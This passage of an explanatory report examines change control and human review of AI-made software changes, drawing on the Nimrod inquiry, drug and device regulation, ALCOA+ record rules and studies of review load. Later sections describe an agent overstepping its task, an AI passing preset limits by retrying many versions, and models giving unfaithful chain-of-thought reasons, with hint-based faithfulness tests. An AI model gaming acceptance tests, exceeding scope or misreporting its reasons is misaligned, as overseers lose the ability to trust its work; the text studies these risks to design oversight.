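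The crews and mechanics could have corrected most of these errors, but nobody had involved them. Haddon-Cave told nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that very few people at the Nimrod's home base knew the safety case existed.

A safety case covers a whole aircraft, whereas a change record covers one alteration. But some of the Nimrod's flaws came from modifications, including one for in-flight refuelling in about 1989, and these were assessed for the safety case many years later. By then, admitting a serious fault would have meant redesigning or restricting an aircraft in service. Someone who fills in a change form after finishing the code is in a similar but milder position, because an honest answer could mean throwing the work away.

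### Why the forms survive

A company can easily count its completed assessments but can't count the accidents it avoided. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish "safety work", activity meant to manage safety, from the prevention of injury itself. They argue that organisations use evidence of safety work in place of evidence that injuries were prevented, which is extremely difficult to obtain.

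They don't conclude that organisations should stop, because safety work may be necessary even when it prevents no injuries. An organisation that did none couldn't convince others that it was doing enough, and might not be allowed to operate. This may be why companies keep forms that their own staff consider useless. A manager who deletes a form gets little credit if nothing goes wrong and could be in serious trouble if something does.

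This argument is theoretical, but the same researchers have also studied people at work. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals often couldn't state an objective for their tasks. A company could ask its staff what each box on the change form is for. If nobody can name a decision that depends on what is entered there, the company could probably remove the box.

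Auditors can make the problem worse, because a company that knows they follow the paper trail will put its effort there. They can check for a signature in seconds, but they can judge an impact assessment only if they understand what is being changed. Haddon-Cave said that audits of military safety cases tended to look at process rather than substance, and he quoted similar evidence from the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector testified there that auditors chased paper trails instead of checking what was happening on the ground, and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

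### When records are worth writing

Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, and he recommended keeping them. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand, in proportion to the risk and written in-house, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. At the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, senior executives said they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions were. This is only testimony, but it fits the Nimrod errors, which any crew member could have spotted.

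Tim Kelly, a safety researcher whose advice the Military Aviation Authority summarises, recommends starting a safety case while its writers can still influence the design. He also advises having someone skilled enough to challenge the argument, and says organisations should worry when all their safety cases start to look alike. For a change record, starting early means writing down the expected effects before the work begins, much as PIC/S asks drug makers to set their acceptance criteria in advance.

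Records also help when a later reader has a use for them. In Mäder and Egyed's experiment, programmers with trace links solved more of their tasks correctly, no doubt partly because the links answered a question they had. Only one computer terminal, at BAE Systems, gave full access to the Nimrod safety case, so a mechanic with a question about a leaking pipe couldn't have used it.

Haddon-Cave also recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that their authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. The wording of a change form can have a similar effect. A form that asks staff how they looked for a change's other effects is harder to complete without looking than one that only asks them to confirm there are none.

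## Can human approval keep pace with AI-made changes?

Human approval can't keep pace if a person has to examine every AI-made change closely. It might if people spend most of their time on the few changes that could do serious harm, but only if changes are sorted accurately by risk. At one software company, the number of proposed changes tripled in about a year while the number of reviewers grew by half. The company coped mainly by letting more changes through without any human comment.

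### How long regulated changes take

Worldwide approval of one change to an approved drug usually takes years, even when the change reduces the risk to patients, according to *Industry One-Voice-of-Quality (1VQ) Solutions* (Ramnarine, Vinther and colleagues, 2020). Many changes need separate approval in each country where the company sells the drug. The paper, which heads of quality at more than 20 drug companies endorsed, argues that companies should handle more changes internally. These companies have an interest in making the delay look bad, and the paper has no data on individual changes. But some of the problems it describes are hard to dismiss. For example, one country's rules may require a factory to make a change that another country hasn't approved yet.

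A single regulator can be quicker. The FDA has 30 days to object to a moderate drug change before the company may start selling the changed drug, and EU banks give two months' notice of some model changes. These are minimum waits, not typical decision times. There seem to be no good public figures for how long a drug factory takes to handle an internal change or a bank takes to validate a model. Some evidence can't be gathered any faster, such as the year of repayments needed to test the car-loan model.

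Much of this time is spent waiting. A change that waits 30 days for a reply may need only a few hours of anyone's attention, so a slow system can still handle many changes if it has enough reviewers. But if a company uses AI to make 1,000 changes a day and each waits 30 days, 30,000 changes are open at any moment. PIC/S expects companies to consider other changes under way, and 30,000 changes form about 450 million pairs. Software could pick out the pairs that touch the same part of a system, provided somebody has kept the record of links between parts up to date.

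### How fast AI-made changes arrive

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling its engineers' output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a set of proposed edits to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version. It is the closest thing most software teams have to a change proposal.

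Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average active developer's output rose from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and the company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load doubled. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

Conditions at this company favoured AI, because it did not limit spending on the tools and had many new projects. When developers adopted AI, they produced 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. Banks and device makers with old software might therefore see a smaller increase in changes, at least at first.

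Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and it concedes that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Independent estimates are lower. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in the work of 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States, and that this had raised developers' output by 3.6%. Their data, published in January 2026, would have missed most of the surge that He and colleagues saw after November 2025.

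More code also doesn't mean proportionally more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. With successive generations of AI tools, commits (saved sets of edits) rose by 40%, then 140%, then 180%. But developers released only 30% more software, according to MIT Sloan's summary. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks and estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that neither easily replaces the other.

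A simplified version of the calculation shows how strong this effect is. Suppose output depends equally on AI effort (A) and human effort (H), both of which start at 1:

Output = ((A⁻³ + H⁻³) ÷ 2)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If A rises 180% to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by only about 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by no more than 26%. Review is only one of the human steps, so a company that hired more reviewers might run into another bottleneck, such as deciding what to build.

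### A million lines in eleven days

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript code. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once for 11 days and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute at their peak. The merged change added just over a million lines. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun.

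Two other copies of Claude reviewed every line. Sumner watched the process, changed the instructions when he saw a recurring problem, and merged the result once Bun's existing tests, with more than a million individual checks, passed on every type of computer. He estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to write it by hand. If a person can read 500 lines an hour, reading the whole change would take about 2,000 hours, or one person's working year. Finishing within the same 11 days would have taken 23 people reading full time. People could therefore have read it all with about a third of the labour Sumner estimated for writing it by hand, but doing so would have cancelled much of the gain.

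Anthropic began shipping the new version inside Claude Code, its coding tool, in June. Willison (2026) found an unreleased Bun version number in his own copy, which supports the claim. Sumner reports that the rewrite removed 128 old bugs and introduced 19 known new ones, which have all been fixed.

The result is impressive, but a translation is unusually easy to check because the new program should do what the old one did. Most changes are meant to alter a program's behaviour, and reviewers can't use the old tests to judge whether the new behaviour is what users need.

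### What reviewers do with the extra work

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Throughout, people approved about half of all pull requests without comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. The share that AI tools reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

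A silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the change, since a careful reviewer who found nothing wrong might leave the same record. Quality didn't visibly collapse either, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly. After submitting an AI-written pull request, developers were more likely than usual to submit a bug fix, but also more likely to submit a new feature, which suggests busy developers more than faulty code. These coarse measures miss many outages, though, and would miss a slow failure like the valsartan impurity.

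AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, even allowing for their size, but they didn't go through more rounds of review. In contrast, Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code, as summarised in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). Neither figure measures how long reviewers spent reading.

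Data from public projects can easily mislead about how often people review AI-made changes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on GitHub received no review. But in projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' pull requests went unreviewed, compared with 35% of the people's. In those projects, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's, so human involvement was about equally likely for both.

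About a quarter of people's comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of their comments on human-written ones. Counting these instructions as human scrutiny would overstate how much the code received.

Reviewers seem wary of AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most respondents initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, yet they reported a largely similar range of checks for both. They also cared more about the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI. This is reasonable, but that person may not have understood the code either.

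### The hours in a day of review

Suppose a company receives 1,000 AI-made changes a day and sorts them into three tiers:

| Tier | Changes a day | Time for each | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 900 | 5 minutes | 75 |
| Medium risk | 90 | 1 hour | 90 |
| High risk | 10 | 16 hours | 160 |
| All | 1,000 | | 325 |

This is work for about 41 people reviewing eight hours a day. Nobody can read code attentively for that long every day. If four hours is more realistic, the company needs 81 people. If the number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, as at He's company, it would have about half the review hours it needed.

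Five minutes is enough to read a small change but not to search for everything else it could affect. The low tier is therefore safe only if the changes in it are low-risk. If the company misclassifies 5% of them, 45 riskier changes a day, or more than 11,000 in a working year, get five minutes of review each. Even if only one in 500 of these caused an incident, the company would have about 22 incidents a year from changes it had approved.

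### Batching, sampling and slowing down

Reviewers could assess related changes together. If they group the 900 small changes in tens and spend 20 minutes on each group, the tier takes 30 hours instead of 75. But each change then gets two minutes, and if a group causes a failure, someone has to work out which of the ten changes was responsible. A problem with one change can also delay the other nine.

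Random sampling is a good way to measure how often the triage is wrong. Suppose reviewers pick 30 of the 900 low-risk changes each day and spend an hour on each. After 20 working days they have examined 600 and would expect to find about 30 in the wrong tier. The company could then be fairly confident that its error rate is between about 3% and 7%, and the sample might also show which kinds of change cause the errors. However, each daily sample would contain only one or two of that day's 45 misclassified changes, so nearly all of them would still get through.

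The company could also slow the AI system down. With only 20 reviewers, it could accept about 490 changes a day and make the rest wait. This would give up some improvements, and delaying a security fix could do more harm than a mistake would have. But if Demirer and colleagues are right about human bottlenecks, the company may lose less finished software than the number of delayed changes suggests. Managers tend to resist slowing down because they measure output. The company that He and colleagues studied had a target for merged pull requests, and a silent approval counted toward it as much as a careful review. The researchers recommend setting targets for the amount and thoroughness of review alongside any target for output.

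### Machine reviewers and shared blind spots

The most obvious way to get more review is to have another AI system do it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested this on 1,000 past changes to public projects, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. The reviewing systems weren't told there was a bug. The best one identified it in its first five comments 71.9% of the time, up from 47.7% for a model released about five months earlier. A review took about ten minutes and cost about $3.

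Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and people found the other half only afterwards. The best system found 64% of the bugs that reviewers had missed, which suggests that it would add a lot to human review. It also missed 20% of the bugs that reviewers had caught. Human and machine review together would have found 82% of all the bugs. That figure is a rough upper limit, because the test includes only bugs that somebody eventually noticed.

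The systems did up to 25.5% worse on 800 changes from one large company's private code. More of those bugs depended on knowledge of the project that wasn't visible in the change. The systems also did worse on larger changes, which is another argument against batching. Some systems relied on misleading descriptions or comments, so an author's wrong explanation can mislead a machine reviewer too. The test measured how many known bugs the systems found but not how many false alarms they raised.

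It also doesn't show how well a model reviews its own work, which is the usual worry when the author and reviewer are built alike. If two reviewers each miss 28% of bugs independently, only about 8% get past both. If the second is a copy of the first, it may miss mostly the same bugs. Yang and colleagues got a 4.7% improvement from using several agents, at more than five times the cost. Independent reviewers should achieve a far larger improvement, though some of the shortfall may come from combining many findings into one short list.

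In the Bun rewrite, Sumner gave each reviewing copy of Claude only the changed code, without the author's reasoning, and told it to assume that the code was wrong. The reviewers caught serious bugs that looked plausible. However, most of the 19 known failures came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one, an instruction inside a safety check ran in the old program but was missing from the released version of the new one. A model that misses such a difference when translating could easily miss it again when reviewing. In another case, the author set a temporary limit and left a comment saying to replace it later. Nobody did, and real projects exceeded the limit.

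A company can reduce the overlap by using a model from another developer, tests that a person chose, or a comparison with the old version's results. None of these guarantees independence. Different models, for example, may have learned from much of the same text.

Here are the results of applying each option to the 1,000 changes. The machine reviewer is assumed to look for misclassified changes in the low tier and send each one it suspects to a person, who spends an hour reviewing it. It is assumed to find 72% of the misclassified changes if it is independent of the author and 30% if it shares the author's blind spots, and to wrongly flag 10% of the correctly classified ones.

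| Option | Reviewer hours a day | Riskier changes that still get 5 minutes or less |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 325 | 45 |
| Batches of ten | 280 | 45 |
| Random sample of 30 | 353 | 43 or 44 |
| Half as many changes | 163 | 22 or 23 |
| Independent machine reviewer | 433 | 13 |
| Machine reviewer with shared blind spots | 417 | 31 |
| An hour for every low-risk change | 1,150 | 0 |

The two machine reviewers take nearly the same amount of human time, because people spend most of the extra hours on false alarms. A company couldn't tell from the workload which reviewer it had and would need the random sample to find out, so sampling and machine review work better together than either does alone.

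### Are most changes harmless anyway?

The number of changes is a partly misleading measure of reviewers' workload, because most changes are trivial or easy to undo. In the example, the 900 low-risk changes take less than a quarter of the reviewers' time, while ten high-risk ones take about half. A company that doubled only its low-risk changes would need nine or ten more people, not 41.

The growth may not be in trivial changes, though. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. As developers used AI more, new features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests overall, while routine maintenance grew at about the average rate. Size is a poor guide to risk, however, as the FDA's software advice makes clear.

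Being able to undo a change helps only if somebody notices the problem in time. The hospital pharmacy could restore its old ordering program in a minute, but patients would still have missed their medicines. Undoing a change also gets harder as other changes build on it. At 1,000 changes a day, up to 10,000 later changes could depend on it after ten days. A company should therefore treat a change as reversible only if it has tried undoing it, knows what would show that the change had failed, and has someone watching for that sign. It could then approve such changes with less review and give its reviewers more time for changes that move money, delete records or reach a patient before anyone can step in.

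## Can a whole range of changes be approved in advance?

Yes, drug and device regulators already do this. The regulator approves a set of limits and a method for checking that a change stays inside them, and the company can then make changes within those limits without asking again. Reviewers spend their time on the limits instead of on every change, which would help if they can't keep up with changes made by AI. But this works only if someone can describe the changes beforehand and measure their effects afterwards.

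### Design space in drug manufacturing

A design space is the set of combinations of material properties and process settings that a drug company has shown to produce medicine of the right quality. The company proposes the space and the regulator assesses and approves it. According to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q8 (R2) on pharmaceutical development* (2017), working inside the space "is not considered as a change". Moving outside it is a change and normally starts the regulator's approval process.

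The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q12 on technical and regulatory considerations* gives an example of a mixing step. One version fixes the mixer at 20 turns a minute for 20 minutes. Another allows a range, called a design space, of 10 to 20 turns a minute and 15 to 25 minutes. Under the second version, the company could slow the mixer to 12 turns a minute without telling the regulator.

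The company can't create such a space by testing each setting separately and combining the ranges. In an invented example, tablets pass if the mixer turns between 180 and 420 times in total and fail otherwise. The company tries speeds from 10 to 20 turns a minute for 20 minutes, which gives 200 to 400 turns. It then tries times from 15 to 25 minutes at 15 turns a minute, which gives 225 to 375. Every batch passes. But 20 turns a minute for 25 minutes makes 500 turns, and 10 turns a minute for 15 minutes makes only 150. Both batches would fail, although each setting is within its tested range.

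This is why the European Medicines Agency doesn't accept a combination of separately proven ranges as a design space. A company can instead define the space with a formula, which here would keep speed multiplied by time between 180 and 420.

The company doesn't have to find out where the process starts to fail, so perhaps nobody knows how close the approved boundary is to that point. A company that developed its design space on small equipment must justify using it for full-scale production. The European Commission considers it especially important that the knowledge behind the design space is available when the company validates the process. But because movement inside the space doesn't count as a change, the change rules don't require anyone to record why they chose 12 turns a minute on a particular day.

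### Protocols for a later change

A company can also get approval for how it will test a later change. ICH's *Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management* (2019), the Q12 guideline, calls this a post-approval change management protocol. The company first submits the proposed change, its rationale, the planned studies and the acceptance criteria, and the regulator approves them. The company later carries out the studies. If the results meet the criteria, it reports them under a lower reporting category or gets a shorter review than it otherwise would.

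The maker of the epilepsy tablet could have used a protocol if it had expected to need new powder suppliers from time to time. The regulator would have agreed in advance to the dissolution test and the capability index of at least 1. A new powder that met both criteria could have gone into production with less delay. One with an index of 0.83 would have had to go through the ordinary procedure.

A protocol can't cover a change that adds risks for patients or needs clinical data to evaluate. It also can't cover significant process changes that the company didn't anticipate, such as reversing the order of two steps. If new information appears after approval, the company must review its original risk assessment before making the change. If the risk has increased, the agreed category no longer applies.

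### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section lets a device maker make changes that would normally need a new 510(k), or a supplement for a device in the highest-risk class, if the changes are consistent with a plan that the FDA authorised with the device. The law covers devices generally, but the FDA's main advice is for devices that contain AI.

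That advice comes from the FDA's non-binding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). According to the National Law Review, the agency issued it as final on 4 December 2024 and reissued it on 18 August 2025. The FDA still listed the 2025 version as final in February 2026, and that version's summary describes the same three parts as the 2024 text.

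In the first part, the description of modifications, the maker lists each planned change and gives a specific reason for it. ISO 13485 doesn't expressly require such a reason for an ordinary design change. The maker also says how often it expects to update the device, whether software or a person will make the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test.

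The second part is the modification protocol. For each change, it describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. The maker sets the acceptance criteria in advance, keeps test data separate from training data, and compares each new version with both the original device and the previous version. A traceability table links each change to the methods that support it.

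The third part is the impact assessment. The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then considers how the changes would affect one another and what their combined effect would be.

A plan must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA also generally expects the indications for use, such as the conditions and patients the device is meant for, to stay the same, though it may allow limited exceptions. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same type or accepting images from another model of scanner, though a change suitable for one device may be too risky for another. The FDA will consider updates that software installs automatically, but says they add complexity and suggests that makers set guardrails for them.

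If the maker doesn't follow its plan, the device generally becomes adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction. Changing the plan itself generally requires another submission. To guard against drift, a maker that uses a device with a plan as the comparison for a new 510(k) must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan.

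### Retraining an image classifier

Suppose a company sells software that looks for broken wrists in adults' X-rays. Its plan allows it to retrain the software once a year on new X-rays from the same types of machine. For testing, the company keeps 1,000 X-rays of broken wrists, 300 of them from patients over 70, and 1,000 X-rays of unbroken wrists.

Because chance affects any test result, the plan sets limits on the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the two overall measures:

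Lower end = result − 1.96 × √(result × (1 − result) ÷ number of X-rays)

If the software finds 92% of the broken wrists, the lower end is 0.92 − 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 1,000), or about 90.3%. The invented results look like this, with lower ends in brackets:

| Measure | Limit | Original | First retraining | Second retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken wrists found | Lower end at least 88% | 90% (88.1%) | 92% (90.3%) | 93% (91.4%) |
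| Unbroken wrists recognised | Lower end at least 85% | 88% (86.0%) | 88.5% (86.5%) | 89% (87.1%) |
| Broken wrists found, over-70s | At most 3 points below the original or previous version | 89% | 91% | 85% |

The first retraining passes every test. The company documents it, updates the labelling and releases the new version without a new submission.

The second retraining has the best overall results, but it fails the limit for older patients. It finds 28 more breaks than the previous version in people aged 70 or under and 18 fewer in those over 70. Perhaps most of the new training images came from sports clinics. A plan with only the first two limits would have allowed this version.

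The company must record the failure and must not release the version. It may repeat the test if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, such as damaged image files. If it wants to sell the version for patients aged 70 or under, it will probably have to go back to the FDA, because the plan doesn't include that change. It would generally also need to go back to the FDA to widen the three-point limit to six. A version for children would fall outside the plan whatever its score, since the plan covers only adults.

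### How often makers use these plans

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had a predetermined change control plan. Fifteen were radiology devices, four neurology and three anaesthesiology. The method seems to suit retraining image classifiers well, although radiology may lead only because it accounts for many of the AI devices. The count doesn't show how many makers had used their plans.

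At least one range of changes has been approved in advance. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same statistical targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original and be no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both the training and the test sets. This single case is little evidence of how safely makers use advance approval in general.

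The EU's AI Act has a similar provision. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 43(4) will require a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the rules, after each substantial modification. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that changes are exempt if the provider defined them at the first assessment and included them in its technical documentation. It also points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. A provider could therefore write "periodic retraining to maintain accuracy" and not know whether that was detailed enough.

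The European Commission has also proposed adding such plans to the EU's medical device rules. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that the plans would help only with changes the maker can anticipate when it applies, and that makers of innovative AI devices often can't do this. It also says that the cost of a new assessment currently often leads makers to sell a static model that loses accuracy as patients and clinical practice change.

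### Which AI-made changes would fit

The wrist software is an AI system whose maker decides how it changes. When an AI system makes the change, advance approval depends on the same two conditions. Somebody must be able to describe the change beforehand, and software must be able to measure whether it has stayed within the limits.

| AI-made change | Described beforehand? | Measurable limits? | Approve in advance? |
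|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the wrist software | Yes | Accuracy on separate test images | Yes |
| Adjust how long the pharmacy program waits | Yes | Longest freeze and share of failed orders | Yes |
| Translate a program into another language | Yes | Same output as the old program, for the inputs tried | For low-risk programs |
| Fix newly reported bugs | Only as a general type | Only if the specification is right | Sometimes |
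| Add a feature | No | No old behaviour to compare with | No |
| Loosen a test or limit | Yes | No, because the limit itself moves | No |

Even the second row needs care, for the same reason as the mixer. Suppose the pharmacy lets an AI system set the waiting time between 2 and 8 seconds and the number of attempts between one and four. Each range could pass testing separately, but with both at their maximum, the ordering screen could freeze for 32 seconds. If staff can tolerate 15 seconds, the waiting time multiplied by the number of attempts should be limited to 15 seconds.

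The third row is harder to judge. The Bun rewrite passed all the old program's tests and still introduced new bugs, so passing them doesn't prove that the new program behaves the same. For bug fixes, the FDA's two laboratory analysers are a useful guide. A team could approve in advance fixes that return a program to a correct specification, but a person needs to decide what the program should do when a fix changes the specification.

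Advance approval works least well where coding agents are most useful. People give an agent open-ended requests because they don't know what the solution will look like, so they can't describe it in a plan. Routine maintenance probably fits a plan best, but at the company He and colleagues studied, new features and bug fixes grew faster than maintenance.

The limits also have to cover everything else the agent might change. If the pharmacy's agent may change only two settings, the release software can check whether any other line has changed and, if so, send the change to a reviewer. The agent shouldn't do this check itself, because it may not recognise that it has gone beyond its task.

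An AI system could also produce 20 versions of the software overnight and test each one, whereas a device maker might retrain its model once a year. Suppose a version that isn't good enough has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 such versions passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The team should limit the number of attempts, record the failures and use fresh test data once the system has received the results. Otherwise, the AI system could meet every limit in the plan without improving the software.

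## Can a rationale written by a machine count as a reliable record?

A rationale written by an AI system can be a reliable record of what the system did, but following the rules for reliable records doesn't make the stated reason true. Drug regulators developed those rules largely to stop people from inventing, altering or backdating laboratory results. The rules suit facts that somebody could have seen or measured, but they provide little guidance on how to check why an AI system chose one option over another.

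### Where ALCOA+ comes from

The best-known summary of the rules is ALCOA+, a checklist for trustworthy records. The original version, ALCOA, stands for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. Stan Woollen of the FDA coined it in the 1990s, according to Redica, a regulatory data company.

The plus sign in ALCOA+ adds the terms complete, consistent, enduring and available. The UK medicines regulator expects the same of records under ALCOA and ALCOA+ (MHRA's *'GXP' Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018)).

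Woollen intended the checklist for judging the quality of laboratory data, and regulators later used it to combat falsification. The FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) says that the agency had increasingly found violations involving data integrity, meaning the completeness, consistency and accuracy of data.

Some of these violations were crude. In one case reported by RAPS, a reviewer's signature on a laboratory worksheet was dated 29 July 2011, two days before the company issued the blank worksheet. The analyst admitted backdating it. At another Indian manufacturer, investigators found bags of torn original records under a stairwell and on a truck, and an analyst had poured acid over records in a bin (FDA's *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited* (2023)). The FDA also found that the company's visual inspectors had manipulated defect counts to keep batches within limits,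 according to Fierce Pharma.

The FDA still listed its 2018 guidance as final in June 2026. The MHRA still lists its own guidance, though an OECD document from 2021 takes precedence for laboratory safety studies. The most detailed definitions are in PIC/S's *Good Practices for Data Management and Integrity in Regulated GMP/GDP Environments* (2021). The FDA and PIC/S texts aren't themselves binding, but they explain binding rules.

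### The nine attributes, applied to an AI agent

Suppose a coding agent cuts the maximum time the hospital pharmacy's ordering program waits for the stock database from 30 seconds to five, and also writes the rationale. Each attribute then requires something slightly different than it would of a chemist with a notebook.

PIC/S expects an **attributable** record to show which person or computer system performed a task and when, so it already allows for a machine. The agent's name alone isn't enough, because a vendor can update the model behind it. The pharmacy would need to record the exact model version, the instructions the agent received, the files it could read and the person in charge. The agent should also have its own login. The FDA is concerned about shared accounts, and if the agent worked under an engineer's account, nobody could tell later which of them had edited a line.

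A record should be **legible**, meaning readable, unambiguous and understandable. An agent can easily produce 300 pages of clear English that no approver will read, so the pharmacy would need a short rationale with links to the relevant parts of the log.

**Contemporaneous.** PIC/S asks staff to record decisions as they make them, including "what influenced the decision at that time". Software can timestamp every entry in the agent's log, which makes backdating harder. But a summary the agent writes at the end may give plausible reasons worked out from the finished code, rather than the ones that influenced its decisions. The pharmacy should therefore keep reasons logged during the work separate from any written afterwards.

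An **original** record is the first capture of the information, which here means the log. If the vendor supplies only a condensed version of the model's reasoning, the pharmacy doesn't have the original. PIC/S warns against relying solely on summary reports, because they often leave out critical supporting data. It also wants companies to evaluate a supplier's quality system before they accept that supplier's summaries.

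**Accurate.** Accurate records are "a truthful representation of facts". If the rationale mentions frozen screens and slow replies, the pharmacy's logs should show them.

The record should be complete, meaning that it contains everything critical to recreating the event. The FDA expects a laboratory to keep even results it had good reason to invalidate, along with the investigation that justified invalidating them. An agent's record should likewise include its failed attempts and discarded tests. Running the agent again with the same instructions might produce a different change, so the pharmacy has to save the agent's output as well as its instructions.

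**Consistent** means that people should create and store records in a standard way, with the same date formats and units throughout. The MHRA adds that the data must contain no contradictions. In the pharmacy's case, the description of the change should match the code.

The record must be **enduring**, meaning that it stays intact for as long as anyone might need it. A vendor may delete old logs or retire the model, so the pharmacy should keep its own copy.

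**Available.** Reviewers and inspectors must be able to read the record throughout that period. If they need the vendor's software to open it, the pharmacy has to make sure they will still have that software.

### A false reason that passes

Suppose the pharmacy does all this. During the work, the agent logs that the database answered 99% of last month's requests within three seconds, and that a five-second limit therefore leaves enough room. The figure is correct, the time on the entry is genuine, and the log is complete.

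But suppose the agent would have chosen five seconds however slow the database was, because that value is common in the code it was trained on. The reply times would then be the wrong explanation for the choice, even though every fact in the record is true.

A strict inspector could object that the entry isn't really contemporaneous, since PIC/S asks what influenced the decision. That reading is reasonable, but the inspector would have no obvious way to detect the problem. PIC/S lists calibrated equipment, validated computers, data review and trained staff among the ways to make records accurate. A laboratory can check a balance with a known weight, but it has no similar standard for checking whether a stated reason is the real one. The MHRA acknowledges a related limit, that controls on the integrity of data don't necessarily guarantee its quality.

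People also give false reasons, as Guidant did when it told the FDA that it was improving a process, and they can be sincerely wrong about their own motives. But investigators can question a person and their colleagues, and the risk of personal liability gives an author some incentive to be truthful.

An agent's explanation of why it made a change may be false and still contain a good justification for the change. If the database always replied within three seconds, a five-second limit would be safe whatever the agent's reason for choosing it. An approver mostly needs to know whether the argument holds. The true explanation matters more to someone who has to predict what the agent will do next, such as a hospital with a slower database that plans to give the agent the same task.

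### Do models report what drove their answers?

Many AI models write out their reasoning step by step, in a "chain of thought", before answering. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately represents the process behind the answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes two common failures, in which the model either gives reasons that don't represent its real reasoning or leaves out something that was important in causing the answer.

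A common test of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful uses a planted hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes one version. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is one of the options the model didn't choose. They look only at cases in which the model switches to the professor's answer, since the hint must have influenced those. If the written reasoning never mentions the professor, the usual version of the test counts it as unfaithful.

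If the hint changes 200 of a model's 1,000 answers and the model's reasoning mentions the hint in 60 of those, the model would score 30%. The researchers deliberately created cases with a hidden influence, so this score wouldn't mean that 70% of all the model's reasoning was false.

The paper's main objection to this test is that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The test can also err the other way, because a model may mention the hint in a final check even though the hint had no effect on its reasoning. The paper's experiments used three fairly small models, so the results may not apply to the systems that companies use to write code.

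*Lie to Me* (2026) summarises other methods. In one study of Claude models, researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is spoiled, the reasoning probably didn't produce it. Other researchers compared three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with models that don't. The reasoning models were substantially more faithful, but the test used only one kind of hint and one set of exam questions.

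According to the same review, faithfulness also varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a pharmacy can't apply one score for its coding agent to every rationale. These tests show that stated reasons can be wrong, but none of them involved a written reason for changing a working program, so they don't show how often a change record would be wrong.

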